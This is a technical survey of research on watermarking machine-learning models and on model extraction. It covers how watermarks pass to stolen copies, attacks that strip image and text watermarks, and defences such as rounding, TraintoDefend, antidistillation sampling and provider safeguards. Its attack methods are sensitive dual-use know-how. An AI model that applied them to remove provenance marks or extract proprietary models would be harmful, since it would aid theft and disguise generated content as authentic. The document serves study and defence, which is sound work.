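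| Task and model | Copy, target label | Copy after WRK, target label | Copy after WRK, either label | Unmarked model, either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 75–79% | 12% |
| CIFAR-20, ResNet-18 | 83% | 56% | 65–71% | 7% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 83% | 61% | 73–77% | 11% |
| DBPedia (text), convolutional network | 93% | 73% | 81–89% | 15% |
| Speech Commands, VGG19 | 92% | 70% | 79–82% | 9% |

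The ranges cover two extraction methods. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 classes, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The lowest of these rates, 65%, is below the 70% minimum in the paper's abstract, but even the 56% rate on the target label alone is far above any unmarked model's rate.

In these tests the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. Xiao and colleagues also tried every pairing of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and report that the architecture made very little difference. All three are convolutional, so there is still no result for transformers.

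The main weakness of the evidence is that WRK targets a kind of trigger that Class-Feature Watermark doesn't use. An attacker who knew the new scheme could collect unrelated pictures of many kinds and train the copy to assign them random labels. The attacker wouldn't need the owner's exact pictures if the copy had learned to group unfamiliar things broadly. Xiao and colleagues tested ten removal methods, none of which does this.

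### Marks that pass through text

A language model can carry its watermark in every reply. In a common design, the service uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and check whether they exceed the roughly 50% expected in unmarked text.

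A surrogate trained on such text cannot separate the mark from the language. If an unmarked victim would produce "big" and "large" equally often in some context, and the mark raises "large" to 70%, the surrogate minimises its training loss by also giving "large" 70%. It therefore learns a little of the mark from every ordinary query, whereas a trigger-set mark depends on inputs the attacker never sends.

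The inherited signal may be weak, but the owner can collect more text from the suspect model. If 55% of its tokens come from the favoured half, a reply of 200 tokens contains 110 of them, only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected 100. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain 5,500, which is ten standard deviations above the expected 5,000. As with triggers, this calculation requires independent observations, so the owner should count a repeated phrase only once.

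Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether language models inherit a watermark when fine-tuned on watermarked text. With access to a suspect model's weights, they could detect that it had been trained on such text with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Inheritance should be strongest when the watermark key uses few preceding tokens, because the surrogate then sees each context often enough to learn which tokens the watermark favours next.

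A watermark inherited through text is good at exposing careless distillers, but a determined attacker can avoid or remove it without losing the benefits of distillation. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks before and after training, using several pairs of models and more than one watermarking scheme. Rewriting the training text with a general paraphrasing tool did not reliably remove the mark. Rewriting it to counter the watermark's rule, as inferred by the attacker, removed the inherited mark thoroughly. So did a correction applied after training, in which the attacker uses changes in the surrogate's probabilities to estimate which tokens the mark favours, then lowers those tokens' scores as the surrogate generates text. This correction also preserved the abilities gained from the victim and added little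 computation.

### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

A model's outputs can also pass on traits that no reader could find in them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on the numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared mainly when the two models shared a base model.

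The mathematics suggests why. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change Δ to them. For any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A small training step on squared error moves the student in the direction $J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

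$$\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta=\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

So a small step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

This argument is not specific to preferences. Many companies fine-tune public base models, and a thief may start from the same one. A trigger-set mark added during that fine-tuning is part of Δ, so it might pass to the thief's surrogate through queries that don't resemble the triggers. It would be much less likely to reach a surrogate with a different base, let alone a different architecture. Owners could test this by copying one marked model into two equally capable surrogates, only one of which shares its base.

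The watermarks that carry over to a different architecture should be those that any capable surrogate can learn from the outputs themselves. A preference for certain words meets this condition because every language model learns word frequencies, although a surrogate that splits text into different tokens may learn the pattern less precisely. A surrogate could in principle learn an invisible pattern present in every picture from an image generator, but the pattern changes the pixels so little that ignoring it barely increases the surrogate's training error. Mosaics of ordinary classes can be learned to the extent that different networks extract similar features from them, which would explain why DeepTracer's watermark weakened but did not vanish when the model was copied between convolutional networks and transformers.

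Whether a watermark survives can depend as much on how the attacker uses the victim model as on the surrogate's design. If the surrogate learns only from the victim's grades, as in the rubric grading that Anthropic reported, a watermark in the victim's word choice cannot pass to the surrogate.

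## Removing watermarks from the outputs of generative models

A box-free watermark is present in every image or text that a service outputs, so an attacker can try to remove it without having the model's weights or training a copy. The attacker may want to pass off a generated image as a photograph, or to collect clean outputs for training a surrogate that won't inherit the watermark. In both cases they edit finished outputs, and their success depends mostly on how the owner added the watermark. It usually depends much less on the generator, though there are exceptions among watermarks built into the generator.

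### Where the mark enters

The usual box-free design for images adds a hiding network and an extraction network, or decoder, and leaves the generator's weights alone. Let $x$ be the generator's clean picture, which the user never sees, $y$ the marked picture that the service releases, and $s$ any unmarked picture. With $W$ for the mark, often a small logo, $W_0$ for a blank image and $D$ for the decoder, the owner trains the two added networks to minimise

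$$L=\sum_y\|D(y)-W\|^2+\sum_s\|D(s)-W_0\|^2+\lambda\sum\|y-x\|^2$$

The first term of the loss makes the mark readable, the second prevents false alarms and the third keeps the mark invisible. The generator affects this loss only through the pictures it produces, so an owner can use the same design to protect a network that removes rain from photographs and one that generates pictures from text prompts. The attacker benefits too, because a marked picture is a clean picture plus a small, structured change, and removing that change doesn't require knowing how the clean picture was made.

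Other schemes build the mark into the generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and Tree-Ring places a pattern of rings in the frequency spectrum of that noise. Gaussian Shading uses the bits of a message to decide which part of the normal distribution each noise value comes from. The owner reads either mark by running the diffusion process backwards to recover the starting noise. Stable Signature instead fine-tunes the generator's final stage so that every picture carries a 48-bit mark.

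KGW, a watermark for text, favours a secret half of the vocabulary. A variant called SIR chooses the favoured tokens by the meaning of the preceding text, and another, Adaptive, marks only places where several next words are plausible. All three change only how a language model samples its next token, so they don't depend on a particular architecture.

### Attacking the decoder, or stand-ins for it

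In 2024, An and colleagues attacked two box-free schemes on a network that removes rain from greyscale photographs. One scheme's decoder needs a secret key and the other's does not. The attacker trains a remover $R$, an image-to-image network, to minimise

$$L_R=\|R(y)-y\|^2+\|D(R(y))-W_0\|^2$$

so that the picture hardly changes but the decoder returns a blank. Training requires the slope of $D$. If the owner lets the public query the decoder, the attacker can estimate this slope by changing a picture slightly in many directions and recording how the answers change. This attack removed both marks from every test picture and could also replace them with a mark of the attacker's choice.

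The usual measure of image quality here is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With 256 brightness levels, 35 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 levels per pixel, and 30 dB to about 8. The remover reached 41.8 dB against the keyed scheme and 34.8 dB against the keyless one.

If the decoder is private, the attacker can train their own hiding network and decoder, train a remover against them, and hope that the remover also works on the real watermark. The table lists this attack's success rates, each followed by the PSNR.

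| Stand-in hiding network | Stand-in decoder | Keyed scheme | Keyless scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | CEILNet | 100%, 28.7 dB | 100%, 30.6 dB |
| CGAN | EEENet | 20%, 31.4 dB | 100%, 32.5 dB |
| ResNet50 | CEILNet | 100%, 27.1 dB | 100%, 28.3 dB |
| ResNet50 | EEENet | 98%, 30.1 dB | 98%, 32.1 dB |
| UNet | CEILNet | 100%, 31.5 dB | 100%, 35.0 dB |
| UNet | EEENet | 4%, 41.1 dB | 24%, 10.1 dB |

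The keyed scheme uses a UNet and an EEENet, so the stand-ins that matched its architecture exactly did worst. The high PSNR in that row means the remover hardly changed the pictures. Removers trained against CEILNet, which has about 34 times as many weights as EEENet, always worked. A larger decoder may detect fainter traces of a mark, which would force the remover to remove the mark more thoroughly. The attacker evidently doesn't need to know the owner's architecture, but can't check which remover has worked without access to the real decoder.

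The results for the keyless scheme are weak evidence of transfer, because its mark was so fragile that ordinary JPEG compression made it unreadable in every picture, even at a quality setting of 90%.

### Getting past the generator

The attack in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the decoder. The attacker sends the service pictures that its generator will leave almost unchanged. A rain remover, for example, barely changes a photograph taken in dry weather, so the difference between the picture sent and the picture returned is almost entirely the watermark. For image editing with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, the attacker masks the picture so that the model can change only a small patch.

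With enough of these pairs, the attacker can train a network to turn marked pictures back into clean ones, which inverts the hiding network. A second method gave better image quality. The attacker trains a network $S$ to imitate the hiding network, uses it to estimate the mark on the original input $a$, and subtracts that estimate from the service's output $y$:

$$\hat x=y-\big(S(a)-a\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 140 in the rainy photograph. The generator changes it to 120 and the hiding network adds 3, so the user receives 123. If $S$ turns 140 into 143, the attacker estimates the mark as 3 and subtracts it from 123 to recover 120. This works to the extent that the hiding network changes the input and the output in similar ways. The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, which was high enough for the attack to work.

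Inversion and subtraction both removed the mark from every test picture, for two marking schemes and both tasks. PSNR was 31.4 to 34.0 dB for inversion and 32.1 to 34.7 dB for subtraction. However, the test of success was lenient, because it counted a mark as removed if the decoder's output had a correlation of 0.96 or less with the true mark. JPEG compression at 50% quality also passed this test every time, with a PSNR of 26.6 to 29.9 dB. A general attack that compresses and rebuilds each picture with an autoencoder succeeded on 97% to 100% of pictures. Subtraction gave image quality 0.1 to 2 dB better than the autoencoder, so the specialised attack has only a modest advantage.

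The attack does need a generator that accepts inputs it barely changes. A service that accepts only text prompts offers no obvious way to submit such inputs. When An and colleagues trained on ordinary queries instead, inversion badly damaged the pictures and subtraction failed to remove the mark. For services that accept pictures, they propose comparing each input with the generator's output and, if the two are too close, returning the input unmarked with a warning. The threshold would have to allow for honest users whose photographs need only small changes, so an attacker could still use inputs that the generator changes about as little.

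### Decoder Gradient Shields

In January 2026 the same group published a defence for owners who want a public decoder. An, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Gradient Shields*, change the decoder's answers just enough to mislead anyone who estimates slopes from them. Their simplest version acts when the decoder's reading $Z$ has a correlation above 0.96 with the true mark. The service then returns

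$$Z^*=W+P(W-Z)$$

where $P$ is a matrix that can be as simple as a positive multiplier for each pixel. Since $Z$ is already close to $W$, an honest user sees the mark as usual. But take one pixel where the mark is 1 and a blank is 0, and let the multiplier be 0.5. If the attacker's remover makes progress and lowers $Z$ from 0.99 to 0.98, the answer rises from 1.005 to 1.01. The attacker's training would treat this progress as a mistake and undo it.

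An attacker who suspects this defence could reverse the sign of every slope. The defence therefore uses very small multipliers, which leave almost no slope to follow, and can draw new ones for each query. In the experiments with sign reversal, it worked when the multipliers were 0.00001 or smaller. Two other versions add small random disturbances to the decoder's input or to one of its internal layers, in directions that barely affect the answer but distort its slope.

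The proofs concern the gradients that the attacker receives, and show that in the simplest version the error signal at the decoder's output turns by between 90 and 180 degrees. Unequal multipliers could change this angle before the signal reaches the picture's pixels, so the proof doesn't by itself establish that a remover can never learn. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which An and colleagues gave their attacker exact gradients, which a real attacker would have to estimate. They tested rain removal and text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion, and the watermark remained readable in every picture. All the experiments used one watermarking framework.

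The simplest defence also stops altering the decoder's outputs once the correlation falls to 0.96. An attacker who starts with images that have already lost part of the watermark might therefore obtain useful gradients.

The shields do not protect against attacks that avoid the decoder, such as the stand-in networks of 2024 and the subtraction method of 2025. An and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. An owner could also stop decoder queries by keeping the decoder private, so the shields are mainly useful where the public needs to check pictures for watermarks.

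### Thirty-two image marks

The attacks above cover very few schemes. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarking schemes against 34 attacks. Owners can apply 26 of these schemes to any finished picture, and the other six are built into diffusion models. The main tests used 1,000 photographs from COCO and 1,000 generated pictures from DiffusionDB as source images.

Detection was measured by how many marked pictures a detector still recognised when it was allowed one false alarm in 10,000 unmarked pictures. This measure favours longer messages. An unmarked picture matches each bit with probability one half, so a 30-bit message needs 26 correct bits (87%) to stay within the false-alarm limit, while a 256-bit message needs only about 159 (62%). However, longer messages are harder to hide without damaging the picture, and a scheme with 1,024 bits did no better than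 some with 256.

No watermark withstood every attack. Many recent ones survived moderate JPEG compression, blurring and small crops, but rotating the image by 30 degrees defeated many of these because their decoders could no longer locate the bits. Schemes that could realign the image withstood rotation better. Among watermarks added after generation, StegaStamp and Robust-Wide were the most robust overall, although StegaStamp also changed the image most visibly. Classical watermarks such as DWT-DCT, which alter an image's frequency components, failed under most attacks.

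Regeneration was the most damaging type of attack. It adds noise to an image or compresses it, then has a generator reconstruct it. Regeneration with FLUX, a recent image generator, erased most watermarks added after the image was generated, but Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, which both place the watermark in the starting noise, survived much better. This is probably because regeneration changes fine detail but keeps the overall composition, which depends on the starting noise.

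Abud and colleagues also tested the watermarks added to finished images on five image collections and found nearly the same ranking on each. The average share of wrong bits differed by only about one percentage point between DiffusionDB and COCO, so it made little difference whether a picture came from a generator or a camera. Resolution mattered more, with the share of wrong bits falling from 21% on the smallest pictures to 15% on the largest. This is because decoders shrink large pictures before reading them, which averages out small changes to the pixels. Regeneration weakened much less at high resolution than attacks that only smooth the pixels.

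### Using one watermark to erase another

Embedding a watermark and removing one are similar problems, since both require an invisible change that alters a detector's output. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) therefore used watermarking methods to remove watermarks. They tested six methods as attacks on eight target watermarks, using two image collections. Two of the targets, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, were built into a diffusion model.

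Applying the same method again with a new message usually did the most damage to watermarks added after generation. The two marks built in during generation were vulnerable to ZoDiac, which writes a ring pattern into a finished picture by running it backwards and forwards through a diffusion model. An attacker might not know which mark a picture carries, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the mark from the picture alone. With only 500 examples of each kind, it was right 95% of the time on DiffusionDB and 88% on COCO. It also recognised four of the marks at least 96% of the time on pictures from a newer version of Stable Diffusion, which suggests that those marks leave similar traces whichever generator made the picture.

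The next table gives the results on COCO when the classifier selected the attack. The last column gives the detection rate after four rounds of regeneration with Stable Diffusion, which damaged the images more. Detection rates are measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Victim mark | Correct bits, before → after re-watermarking | Detected after re-watermarking | Detected after regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
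| Pixel Seal | 100% → 51% | 3% | 3% |
| Video Seal | 100% → 52% | 5% | 11% |
| StegaStamp | 100% → 59% | 22% | 90% |
| WAM | 100% → 71% | 86% | 27% |
| RoSteALS | 99% → 75% | 99% | 98% |
| ZoDiac | no message | 46% | 86% |
| Stable Signature | 98% → 54% | 4% | 4% |
| Tree-Ring | no message | 28% | 93% |

Bulychev and colleagues count RoSteALS as defeated because its error correction can't recover the message when only 75% of the bits are correct. But the watermark can still support an ownership claim, because the owner knows which 100 bits to expect, and 75 matches are five standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance.

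The results for built-in marks seem to conflict with those of Abud and colleagues, who found such marks practically immune to marks added on top. But they didn't include ZoDiac among their attacking marks, and ZoDiac is much more invasive than most marking tools because it re-creates the whole picture with a diffusion model. That alone could explain the loss of Stable Signature, which regeneration also erases. Tree-Ring survives regeneration, so ZoDiac probably defeats it by writing a new pattern over the same part of the frequency spectrum. The classifier often confused Tree-Ring with ZoDiac, which fits this explanation. Neither study included a test of ZoDiac on Gaussian Shading, so it remains unclear whether the built-in marks that best resist regeneration would survive ZoDiac.

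Re-watermarking also leaves the attacker's own mark in the picture. If the owner's mark has disappeared, the two parties may each hold a version with only their own mark, and the decoder can't show which mark was added first. The owner would need a dated record of the picture or the mark.

### Why repeated small changes should erase any mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can resist a determined attacker if the attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the prompt and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality. The attacker changes the output repeatedly and keeps each change only if the result is still good. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or need to know which watermarking scheme was used. The output's meaning can also change. A student who wants an unmarked essay, for example, will accept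 a different essay that would get the same grade.

Consider a text of 200 words, 70% of them from the favoured half of the vocabulary. Suppose that every position has equally good alternatives from both halves. Each change picks a position at random and chooses its word again without regard to the key. After $t$ changes, the expected share of favoured words is

$$50\%+20\%\times\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^t$$

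The share starts 5.7 standard deviations above chance. After 200 changes it is 57%, about two standard deviations above chance, and after 400 it is 53%, less than one standard deviation above chance.

The general proof treats the good outputs as nodes in a graph, with edges for the changes an attacker can make. If the attacker can reach every node and doesn't get stuck in a cycle, a long enough random walk ends at an output that hardly depends on where it began. The secret key affected only the starting output, so the final one is no more likely to carry the mark than an unrelated output. The owner can't make the detector more lenient without also flagging unwatermarked outputs. The number of steps needed grows with $1/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix in absolute value. When $g$ is close to 1, the walk may take far too long to be practical.

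Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks with the language model Llama 2 7B. The attack used a smaller model to replace short stretches of text. The average detection score fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations to between 0.7 and 1.6. In quality comparisons made with GPT-4, the successfully altered texts rated only slightly worse than the originals, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also report removing two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with little loss of quality.

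### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using text watermarked with KGW, SIR and Adaptive. To see whether the walk forgets its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two original answers the altered text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the walks had clearly not reached the state that the proof requires.

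This doesn't show that the marks survived, because complete mixing is enough to remove a mark but isn't necessary. In the 200-word example, the subject and the order of the argument might never change, so a reader could always trace the text to its source, but the mark would be undetectable after a few hundred changes.

Their measurements of removal are a stronger objection. Across several kinds of change, from single words to whole documents, the attack removed the mark only 26% of the time. The success rate fell to about 10% when people checked that the resulting texts were still as good as the originals. Errors by the automatic judges, which accumulate over hundreds of changes, were part of the reason. The best judge had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77%, and human readers found about a quarter of the altered texts it approved worse than the originals.

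These judges were based on GPT-4o and other models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a better judge. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. But someone with an unmarked model as good as the marked one doesn't need the attack, since they can generate a fresh answer. The argument matters most for attackers whose models can judge and edit good text but can't write it as well as the marked model.

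Regeneration can change an image substantially in one step while keeping it attractive. In tests by Abud and colleagues, images rebuilt with FLUX got some of the highest scores from automatic measures that judge an image by itself, although comparison with the originals showed considerable changes. This supports both assumptions for watermarks added after generation, although people checked the quality only for text, not for images.

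Marks in the starting noise are harder to remove by regeneration because it preserves the composition. The attacker in the impossibility argument can also change the composition, so with enough changes these marks should disappear too. But this requires an attacker who will accept any good picture for the prompt. One who wants a particular picture can make far fewer changes, and the proof does not guarantee that those will remove the mark.

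## Making extraction harder for every class of model

A watermark may deter theft, but an owner can only use it after the model has been stolen. To prevent extraction, an owner can change what the interface returns, how they train the model, who may query it, or where they keep the weights. Owners can apply most of these measures to any class of model, but several have failed once attackers took them into account, usually because they blocked one step of an existing attack and left the valuable information in the model's answers.

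### Rounding and noise

Rounding is the simplest defence, because a service can round any model's outputs without retraining the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested it on small models. Rounding confidence scores to two or three decimal places weakened one attack, but the attack still did far better than one that saw only labels. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that adding noise, returning only labels or detecting the attack would easily break their crease method, but later attacks worked with labels alone.

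Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested rounding against the same method. Their service replaces each output $f(x)$ with

$$f_r(x)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{s}\right),\qquad s=2^{1-N}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. With 32 bits, $s$ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the outputs change by about one part in ten billion, which no user would notice. But the original attack depends on even smaller differences, and rounding turns them into zeros.

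Noman and colleagues then designed an attack that uses the largest possible steps instead of the smallest. In the earlier example, $f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1)$, the slope along $x_1$ is 6 where the neuron is active. Suppose the service rounds to two decimal places. If two inputs are 0.002 apart, their outputs differ by 0.012. After rounding, the difference is 0.01 or 0.02, so the attacker estimates a slope of 5 or 10. If the inputs are 2 apart, the outputs differ by 12, and rounding can change the estimated slope by at most 0.005.

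The attacker measures the slope on each side of a crease and subtracts one from the other. In this example the slopes are (6, −3) and (0, 0), so the difference is proportional to the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The inputs used to measure any one slope must all lie on the same flat piece of the graph, which limits how far apart they can be.

The table shows how many runs succeeded. Noman and colleagues ran the original attack on nine small ReLU networks and the new one on six.

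| Bits | Average change in outputs | Original attack | Large-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | 8 of 9 | – |
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The large-step attack counted as successful if the copy's average output error was below 50%, a lenient threshold. At 32 bits, though, the best copies had errors of only about 0.01%.

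Noman and colleagues conclude that the owner has to round to 16 bits or fewer. Hardly any user would notice a change of five parts in a million, so this would still be worth doing. But rounding to 16 bits is unlikely to stop other attacks. In a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the large-step attack produced useful copies at 16 bits and even at 8. By fitting a network to many answers at once, Zheng and colleagues also recovered whole transformer blocks from 16-bit arithmetic, whose resolution is far coarser than 5 × 10⁻⁶. How much rounding is enough therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as the victim's architecture.

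Light rounding does almost nothing against functional extraction, because a surrogate learns the same thing from a probability of 0.7 as from 0.70003. Withholding probabilities has a larger but uneven effect. In the DeepTracer experiments, it made copies less accurate on CIFAR-10 but slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. Whether or not it made copies less accurate, honest customers who need to know how confident the model is would lose that information.

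An attacker can reduce random noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers; 100 repeats cut the noise to a tenth. The service could prevent this by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated. But *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can use saved inputs and outputs to learn to reverse a fixed distortion.

### Training a model to resist extraction

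Kurian and Aysu tried to stop weight recovery through training in *Train to Defend* (2025). Their method, TraintoDefend, penalises differences between the incoming weights of chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\|W_i-W_j\|^2$$

If two neurons switch on together, the attacker's measurement mixes their weights. Existing attacks took between 14 minutes and four hours to extract unprotected networks, but failed to extract protected ones within 48 hours.

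Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the defence worked for a different reason. Two neurons with similar weights can switch at different inputs. For example, neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.02)$ have identical weights but switch at 0.5 and 0.51. An attacker who takes steps of 0.001 around 0.5 sees only the first neuron switch. In six protected networks, no step of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer neurons at once.

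The attack failed because it grouped its measurements incorrectly. An attacker measures each neuron at several creases and has to work out which measurements come from the same neuron. The old program matched two measurements if enough of their weight ratios agreed, which for images with 784 pixels meant ten. Similar neurons easily passed this test, so the program merged all the first-layer neurons.

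Wu and colleagues instead look for a single scale that aligns all the weights. For instance, the measurements (2, −1, 0.5) and (4, −2, 1.4) agree on the ratio of the first two weights, but doubling the first measurement gives 1 in the third place rather than 1.4. The biases must also match at the same scale. This change raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most two parts in ten million. The tests covered only the first layer of small, fully connected ReLU networks, but TraintoDefend's designers had recommended protecting that layer because the attack has to recover it before moving to the next.

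Combining TraintoDefend with rounding might work better. Rounding forces the attacker to take larger steps, which are more likely to switch similar neurons together. In Wu and colleagues' widest network, steps of 0.001 switched similar neurons together about 3% of the time, while steps of 0.0001 never did. The combination would need testing, because an attacker who knew about both defences might still find a way to separate the neurons.

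*MISLEADER* (2025) defends against functional extraction. It trains the victim to answer ordinary inputs correctly while making a simulated copy perform badly. Checking each change to the victim would in principle require training a new copy, so the method uses an approximation. It imitates the attacker's queries by altering ordinary training data, and answers with an ensemble of distilled models that have different architectures. This mix makes the defence less dependent on one architecture, but doesn't show that it works against every model an attacker might train.

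The two aims of *MISLEADER* also conflict, because correct labels help an attacker as much as an honest customer if both send the same pictures. The defence can distort the probabilities more freely than the labels, but an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels.

### Treating unusual graph queries differently

Some defences avoid this conflict by distorting only the answers to suspicious queries. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026) propose GraphRP for graph networks in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*. They note that noise suited to image models can do more damage in graph networks, because message passing spreads an error at one node to its neighbours.

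GraphRP keeps the original weights unchanged and adds learned disturbances to the node vectors at each layer. A gate compares the structure of each submitted graph with typical structures from the training data and outputs a number α between 0 and 1. If the graph is familiar, α is near 0 and the network answers as usual, but if it is unfamiliar, α approaches 1 and the disturbances distort the answer. Wen and colleagues train the disturbances in a way that should increase the error of a copy trained on the distorted answers.

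The GraphRP paper reports that the defence lowers the accuracy of copied models by up to 17% compared with earlier defences, whether the service returns probabilities or labels, and that accuracy stays high for ordinary users. It also proves a lower bound on the attacker's error, but the proof assumes, among other things, an optimal attacker and a loss that is approximately quadratic near the solution.

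GraphRP's more important assumption is that attack queries look different from ordinary ones. But Xu and colleagues got their best copies when their queries resembled the graphs the copy would later be used on. GraphRP should therefore work best against attackers whose queries don't resemble those graphs, and these attackers already get the worst copies. An attacker with a few hundred genuine examples might never trigger the gate.

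The idea should carry over to other classes of model, since every neural network has internal vectors that an owner can disturb. But the gate is specific to graphs, so an image or language model would need its own way of recognising unusual inputs. That would be especially hard for a general chatbot, because its ordinary users ask about almost anything.

### Poisoned reasoning traces

Savani and colleagues' method, antidistillation sampling, makes a language model's written reasoning poor training material without trying to identify attackers. It changes which words the model chooses as it writes out its reasoning, but the text still leads to a good answer. The owner doesn't know what model an attacker will train, so the method uses a smaller model, called the proxy, in its place.

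To choose each token, the owner needs to know how much training on it would harm the proxy. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning problems and $g$ the gradient of that loss with respect to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$. A small training step on token $x$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)$, so it changes the loss in proportion to

$$\Delta(x)=g\cdot\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)$$

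Calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also measures how fast the log-probability of $x$ changes when the weights move in the direction $g$. The owner can therefore estimate it for all tokens at once by comparing two slightly altered copies of the proxy:

$$\Delta(x)\approx\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta_P-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

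The service then adds $\lambda\Delta(x)$ to the score that its own model, the teacher, gives to each token. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4, and their values of Δ are −0.5 and 1. With λ and the sampling temperature both set to 1, the weights become $0.6e^{-0.5}=0.36$ and $0.4e^{1}=1.09$, so the service now chooses "thus" about 75% of the time. A higher λ harms the student more, but also makes the service choose more words to which the teacher gives a low probability.

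In the main experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of similar size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and the student scored 52% after ordinary distillation. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to as low as 40%, but reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4%. Making the teacher's choices more random, with the same loss of teacher accuracy, left the student at about 52%.

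The effect therefore holds when the student comes from a different family than the proxy, even though the calculation uses the proxy's gradients and the student's gradients will differ. This is probably because many of the same continuations help or harm language models trained on similar text. However, Qwen and Llama are both transformers that predict the next token, so the result doesn't show that the effect would hold across model classes.

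A related method, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), rewords the teacher's reasoning while trying to preserve its information. It worked against students of several sizes and types. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.8% on a mathematics contest after training on the reworded text, compared with 54.2% after training on the original. But a thief may well accept a copy that scores about seven points lower. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which proposes its own rewriting methods, describes the leading earlier defences as impractical because they significantly degrade the teacher as well as the student.

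Tests of these defences usually stop when distillation ends, but an attacker can keep training the student. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that had seemed effective failed after the student went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The stolen reasoning then only has to give the student a good enough start. They conclude that any defence that lets an attacker reconstruct approximate reasoning is probably ineffective.

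### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic and OpenAI now withhold as much of their models' exact reasoning as they can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the fall to restricted access to Claude's reasoning and quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

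These restrictions added to the measures Anthropic had described in February. It had built classifiers to recognise distillation and requests for step-by-step reasoning, developed tools to find coordinated accounts, and tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. It also shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. Banning accounts had a limited effect because resellers replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

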